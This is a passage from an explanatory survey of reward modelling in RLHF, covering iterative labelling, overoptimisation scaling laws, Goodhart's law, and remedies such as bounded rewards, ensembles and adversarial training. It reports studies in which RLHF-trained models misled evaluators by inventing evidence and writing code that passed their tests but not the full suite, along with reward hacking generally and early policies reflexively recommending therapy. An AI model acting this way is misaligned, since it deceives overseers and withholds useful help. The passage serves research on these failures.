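Some faults probably came from the labelling. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. The recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had the opposite fault.

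### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

The projects differed in when they collected labels. Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training, so that contractors always saw recent behaviour. To test whether this mattered, they repeated the experiments with simulated labels collected only at the start. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the early clips had covered only part of the game. Stiennon and colleagues sent out large batches of summaries from several generations of policies and retrained on all the labels collected so far. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, and some came from PPO policies.

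Anthropic made the cycle regular. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe crowdworkers who held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two responses at each turn. The helpfulness data came in three parts:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
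|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF and replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

In each round the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones before refitting. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse. The falling accuracy in the table suggests that better responses are harder to tell apart.

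Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this cycle to earlier ones, but the later policies also had more data and better settings. To control for these differences, the researchers compared two policies that differed only in their reward models' training data. One reward model was trained on the 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the other on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

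This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters as well as the number of labels. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs no RLHF policy. The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of its work probably improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better judges.

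Fresh labels were necessary because crowdworkers' preferences for successive versions of a policy did not match the win rates that the reward model predicted. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policy's responses. They also looked for the problem without new human judgements, by fitting separate reward models to two halves of the data and training a policy against one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This check cannot reveal errors that both halves of the data share.

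Their runs also produced the pattern that Korbak and colleagues could not explain, in which reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues suggest a simple reason. If training moves the policy a small distance ε from its starting point, the average reward changes by about aε, for some constant a. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the start, so it has no linear term and grows as bε². Eliminating ε gives

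gain in reward ≈ a · √( D_KL / b )

The argument holds for any smooth reward function, good or bad, so a straight line on such a plot doesn't show that people like the responses. The KL penalty can't have affected the pattern much, because its weight was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so it typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward.

More rounds did not correct a flaw in how the researchers asked for labels. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses from the model and picked the more harmful one, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Early policies scored well simply by recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

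Repeated labelling also takes a lot of data. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tried two rounds on a single task, in which people asked a simulated agent to build towers of various objects. The first round alone used 55,000 episodes of interaction. To study repeated labelling more cheaply, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) replaces the people with a reward model much larger than the ones it trains.

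### Whether the preferred answer is correct

Preference training can make answers more accurate when judges can check them. On tasks where the response should use only the text supplied, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anthropic's crowdworkers had less to check responses against, and they often preferred ones with broken web links, even though Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful". The same workforce preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers warn against reading much into this figure, and the broken links are one reason for caution.

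In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured preference and correctness separately on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the task's unit tests, about 34 on average.

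For QuALITY the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and another against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments for this kind of question. For APPS they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. A pilot study found that people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

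The paid evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
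| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, but all three would have looked like successes if only approval had been recorded. When the reward was fitted to verdicts on arguments, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

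Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF than before and wrote slightly more tests, but the outputs had become harder to fault. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but after RLHF the inventions were more relevant and the arguments more consistent. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, a program from the model after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

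Reading a 5,000-token passage, perhaps 3,700 words, within the three-minute limit would take more than 1,200 words a minute. Evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's own argument, and people with more time might have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues reply that much real feedback comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a response. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and in the APPS experiment the reward came from a weak automatic check rather than a fitted reward model.

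The QuALITY policy may also not have been given the passage during reinforcement learning. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and the answer options as the policy's input at that stage, but not the passage. If so, the policy had little chance of becoming more accurate by reading better, and inventing plausible evidence was an obvious way to raise its score.

A control experiment partly answers this. The researchers retrained the models and rewarded them only for being correct, which for APPS meant passing all the tests. In both tasks, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the original rewards. On APPS, their confidence also became a better guide to whether the code worked. On QuALITY, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as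 unsure.

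## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Ziegler and colleagues took their gold reward from a classifier of product reviews. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model, which can judge responses to any kind of prompt. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, fitted smaller proxy reward models to the labels, and optimised policies against the proxies, tracking both gold and proxy scores throughout.

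The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy, which usually had 1.2 billion parameters, produced pairs of responses, and the researchers always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth for testing. They optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and most PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

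With both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. One question from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
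| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Single questions like this one are erratic. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: G(d) = d · (a − c·d)

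reinforcement learning: G(d) = d · (a − c·log d)

The constants a and c differ for each method and each proxy. (They are α and β in the original paper, but here β is the KL penalty weight.) Roughly, a is the rate at which optimisation first increases the true reward, and c is the rate at which this benefit declines.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2cd, which is zero at d = a/(2c). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − c − c·log d, which is zero when log d = a/c − 1. Substituting these values of d into the curves gives the heights of the peaks.

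| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2c) | e^(a/c − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4c) | c · e^(a/c − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | a/c | e^(a/c) |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

If a = 0.8 and c = 0.16 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples by the usual formula. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. The number of samples required therefore partly protects best-of-n from losing its gain, whereas a long reinforcement learning run can easily go past 25 nats.

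The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning law this way. That law also cannot hold at the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. However, alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

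PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, as it had in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation trial. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated how much of this is waste. They prove that for the optimal policy π*,

gain in reward = β · ( D_KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + D_KL(π_ref ‖ π*) )

For responses A, B and C at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.267. Their sum, 0.564, equals the rise in average score from 0.50 to 1.06 found earlier. For a summarisation task and a safety task, the researchers used samples from the starting model to estimate the highest reward possible at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it.

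When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against the KL divergence, the curves for best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak.

### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better, and their constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, *a* barely depended on proxy size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller *c*, which makes the peak later and higher.

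More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

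Runs with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given divergence. A larger penalty made a run settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping it early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

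The same rise and fall occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways this can happen.

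In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting a high proxy score then partly selects lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed around zero, with variances V for the gold reward and W for the noise, a response with proxy score s has an average gold reward of

s · V / (V + W)

If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, a response with a proxy score of 2 has a gold reward of 1.5 on average. The proxy score is too high, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold reward on average, so this overestimate cannot explain why the gold reward falls.

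Extremal Goodhart can make the gold reward decline. It occurs when the proxy tracks the gold reward on ordinary responses but not on unusual ones. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart accounts for most of the decline, and so for the constant c.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. The researchers considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the laws may not hold for models that can.

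The distinction affects how much fresh labels can help. Suppose developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − c·log(d/k)) = d · (a − c·log d) + c·d·log k

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. It grows with c, so new rounds reduce the harm from unusual responses, but not from ordinary noise, which affects a. The formula must fail for large k, because it predicts that the gain grows without limit as rounds get shorter.

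### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy may use M comparisons and move at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain is then at most

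σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the first, let R be the reward of the selected response and μ the average reward. A standard inequality states that, for any t > 0,

t · gain ≤ K + log E_ref[ e^(t(R − μ)) ]

Since the reference policy selects without regard to reward, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

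The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels give no information about any others. No policy can do better on average than the best of those 2pM responses, and the maximum of that many normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

Because the logarithm grows so slowly, extra data raises the ceiling very little:

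| Comparisons M | Ceiling if p = 1 (in units of σ) | KL divergence at which data becomes the limit | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 nats | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 4.69 | 11.0 nats | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 13.3 nats | 4.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59 | 15.6 nats | 4.69 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 10% if p is 1, and by 17% if p is 0.01. The third column gives a suggested stopping point for optimisation. Stopping earlier leaves information in the labels unused, and going further cannot raise the ceiling.

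The theorem explains why gold reward plateaus, but not why it declines. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that assigns each response its expected gold reward given the labels. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theoretical model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise to new text. The number p loosely represents this ability to generalise.

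The researchers therefore tested the law's shape with real networks. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA to produce the labels. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √(log M) did, 95.4% compared with 95.1%. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. Each tenfold increase in data from 3,000 comparisons onwards adds 0.38, then 0.34, then 0.31 to √(log M), while log M rises by equal steps. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fitted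 better by a statistically significant margin. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the results mix the effect of more labels with that of more varied prompts.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and the closed form of the optimal policy without training a policy. For the closed form, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. Neither method can move more than about 9 nats from the reference policy, and PPO often goes much further.

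### When a few errors are enormous

The KL penalty limits how much more often a policy can produce rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this limit offers no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the error exceeds t in a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's responses. A new policy raises that fraction to 10/t and otherwise changes nothing. Each of these responses adds more than t to the score, so the average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is roughly

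(10/t) · log(10·t²)

At t = 1,000, the policy gives such responses 1% of the time and the divergence is 0.16 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 responses and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The policy can thus gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its responses stay the same and so does its usefulness. If the fraction were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t became.

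Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

To see which case applies, they examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of random or generated texts looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find more extreme errors.

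Light tails and independent errors would together rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, so at least one of these conditions must fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad responses exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores would go mainly to mediocre responses with large positive errors, because those are far more common than excellent responses.

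### Bounded rewards

Bounding the score rules out enormous errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference one. It rises quickly while the two scores are close and flattens near 1.

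In the earlier example, the reward model mistakenly gave the rare response D a score of 10, and the optimal policy at β = 1 gave D 91% of the time. If r_ref is 0.5, the new rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.38, 0.62, 0.82 and 1.00. Because this range is narrower, β must fall to 0.22 to keep the same preference for C over A. D's share is then less than 1%. The method has the same drawback as the chi-squared penalty, since it would limit D just as much if the score of 10 were correct.

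Fu and colleagues compared their method with seven other remedies by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the data. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the resulting responses with the supervised model's. Some of the length-adjusted win rates were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
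| Score from a reward model with the averaged weights of several | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the average score. The size of the improvement is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the comparison is with training on the unmodified score, which collapsed almost completely. Earlier stopping or a larger KL penalty would have reduced that collapse. The method also helped less with GRPO, which has no value network, so much of the benefit may come from keeping PPO's value network stable rather than from correcting the reward.

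Bounding the reward can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose true reward is profit. A few huge gains and losses dominate financial returns, and a capped reward would give the program no incentive to account for them.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also fit several reward models and distrust a score when it varies between them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted groups of five proxies to the same labels, changing only the random seed. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

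If four models score D at 0 and one scores it at 10, using the average score of 2 reduces D's share under the optimal policy from 91% to about 0.3%. Using the lowest score, 0, reduces it further. But if all five models score D at 10, none of the three rules changes D's share.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented any decline up to n = 12,500, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score and variance methods also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which limited the gold score considerably.

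Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three scoring heads reached a gold score similar to that of three separate networks.

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles could practically eliminate overoptimisation with best-of-n. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less hopeful after experiments with human labels. They pretrained language models of three sizes, five times each with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more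 than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When a single reward model selected summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the supervised model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members did not.

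Some faults remained even with the more varied ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims contains few errors. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so penalising disagreement between the models did not prevent them.

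Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this theoretically. As an ensemble grows, a policy optimised against its average score approaches the one optimised against the average of all reward models the same procedure could produce. Averaging cancels the random errors but leaves any error that the procedure makes consistently.

### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Developers can search for responses like D before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to produce responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as preferred, and refit the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses.

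The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 8 billion. On 128 test prompts, every attack produced a response that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below it. Optimising a policy too far against the proxy produced such a response only 1.3% of the time. The method also succeeded against three leading public reward models in more than 80% of attempts, with responses that lacked punctuation or had random text in the middle. Policies trained against the corrected reward models could train for three times as many steps before declining in quality.

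In the same experiments, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the adversarial ones. Penalising disagreement throughout training therefore adds noise to the scores of ordinary responses. Using disagreement to search for bad responses works well, but it cannot find a flaw that both reward models share.

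### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model, like the proxy, is a neural network trained on preference pairs, so the two may share errors that people would not make. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this. They measured less decline when they judged policies with a large reward model fitted to the same preference data as the proxies than when they used a language model not trained on that data. Experiments with closely related gold and proxy models may therefore understate overoptimisation.

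Simulated labels also lack the systematic errors found in human labels. The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were always consistent, and Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random. People's mistakes follow patterns, such as preferring agreement or overlooking a wrong drug dose, and a reward model can learn a pattern much more easily than random noise. A gold model with fixed parameters also doesn't reproduce the errors that the judges in earlier sections could make when they ran out of time or formed false beliefs about what an assistant did.

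Gao and colleagues' experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the labels. The main omission, which they describe as a second source of overoptimisation, is the gap between the labels and what people actually want. In the riddle about the thing full of holes, the gold model scored the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so even a proxy that copied it perfectly would have chosen the pothole.

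## Experiments on which reward models train better policies

Developers can choose among dozens of public reward models, or fit their own with different data and settings. Training a policy against each candidate would be the best test, but it costs too much, so developers usually compare the candidates' accuracy on held-out preferences and assume that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. Gao and colleagues' experiments give this assumption some support, since larger proxies fitted to the same labels led to higher gold reward. Experiments with a wider range of reward models since 2024 have often found only a weak link between accuracy and policy quality, or none.

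### How accuracy benchmarks work

An accuracy benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with several responses, one of which the benchmark's makers have marked as best. The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the marked response gets the highest score, by any margin.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts have one good response and three faulty ones, so guessing picks the good one 25% of the time. A reward model that scores the good response above any given faulty one 80% of the time would score it above all three only 51% of the time if its errors were independent.

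| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected responses | Main check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote, then the researchers |
| Safety | 450 | Complying with a harmful request | GPT-4o with a rubric, then the researchers |
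| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | The way the responses were produced |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | The researchers |

In the last domain, a prompt might ask for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. The final score is the average over the six domains. The best reward model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1.

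A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which responses the test compares. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 32 responses to each question from a single language model and paired right answers with wrong ones. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork chose the right answer in 56% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The same reward model scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, about three times what guessing would score. The comparison is rough because the two tests also use different questions, but policy training, like the 2024 test, requires the reward model to distinguish between responses from a single model.

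### A good predictor for best-of-n but not for PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark predict the results of optimisation. For best-of-n, they used a supervised version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard evaluations, and had 113 reward models select from them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. They chose this fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice mattered less.

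They then trained the same supervised model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine evaluations. The supervised model scored 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
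| Built on Tülu 3, with training prompts from another source | 2 | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by barely one point. In the published scores for this group, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine cases. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

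The correlation across all 17 reward models is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst one, which scored 6.1. A benchmark can therefore seem to predict training results because the comparison includes a reward model that no developer would use.

Three of the reward models allow a cleaner comparison, because Malik and colleagues fitted them to the same data with the same learning rate and number of passes. The one built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 69.4 on the benchmark, and the two built on Tülu 3 scored 59.1 and 60.0. The Llama-based model was also slightly better at best-of-16 selection. But the policy trained against it with PPO scored 56.4, while the policies trained against the other two scored 60.3 and 59.5.

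Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Lineage has a narrow meaning here, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct count as different lineages even though both descend from the same pretrained network.

The reason lineage matters is less clear. The scores may have had a different scale, which would have the same effect as changing the KL penalty. Repeating the mismatched runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 did not remove the gap, but this is a small change in β. PPO can also move much further from the starting policy than best-of-16 can, and so reach more responses that the reward model overrates.

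The similar results in the first row may also hide differences between the reward models. For each policy, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training runs. A reward model whose policy soon declined could therefore look as good as one whose policy could be trained for much longer before declining.

Other accuracy benchmarks would not have helped, because scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other tests across the same 17 reward models.

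### The spread of the scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a property that accuracy ignores. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

Var(r) = E_{y∼π}[ ( r(x,y) − r̄ )² ]

where r̄ is the policy's average score. Suppose each response has its own logit. The derivative of the average score with respect to the logit of y is π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − r̄). A probability is never smaller than its own square, so

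(length of the gradient)² = Σ_y π(y|x)²·(r(x,y) − r̄)² ≤ Var(r)

If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the objective is almost flat and training hardly changes the policy. This holds even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. When this variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy.

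Responses A, B and C from the earlier examples show the effect. Their true scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the policy initially gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A fourth response, X, is nonsense with a true score of −1, and the policy initially gives it about one time in a million. The table compares three reward models after ten gradient steps of size 1 on the policy, with exact gradients and no KL penalty.

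| Reward model | X | A | B | C | Reward variance at the start | True average after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| Compressed | −1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.64 |
| Flawed | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.86 |

The exact and compressed models rank the responses in the same order, so both are perfectly accurate, and their highest and lowest scores are the same. But most of the compressed model's range is the gap between X and the other responses, and the policy almost never produces X. This makes the gradient a tenth as large as with the exact model, so the average true score has risen only from 0.50 to 0.64.

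The flawed model wrongly scores A above B. Two thirds of the pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy consist of A and B, so the flawed model ranks only a third of such pairs correctly. Ten steps of training against it still produce a better policy than ten steps against the compressed model.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. A much weaker policy that gave X half the time and A half the time would have a reward variance of 1.96 under the compressed model and 0.25 under the exact one, so it would improve faster at first with the compressed model. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

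Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results so much better than PPO results.

Multiplying the compressed model's scores by ten would solve the problem in the example. But in practice, developers estimate the gradient from samples, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so it would give the exact and compressed models identical advantages in the example. The problem therefore probably depends on the training algorithm.

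### Tests with language models

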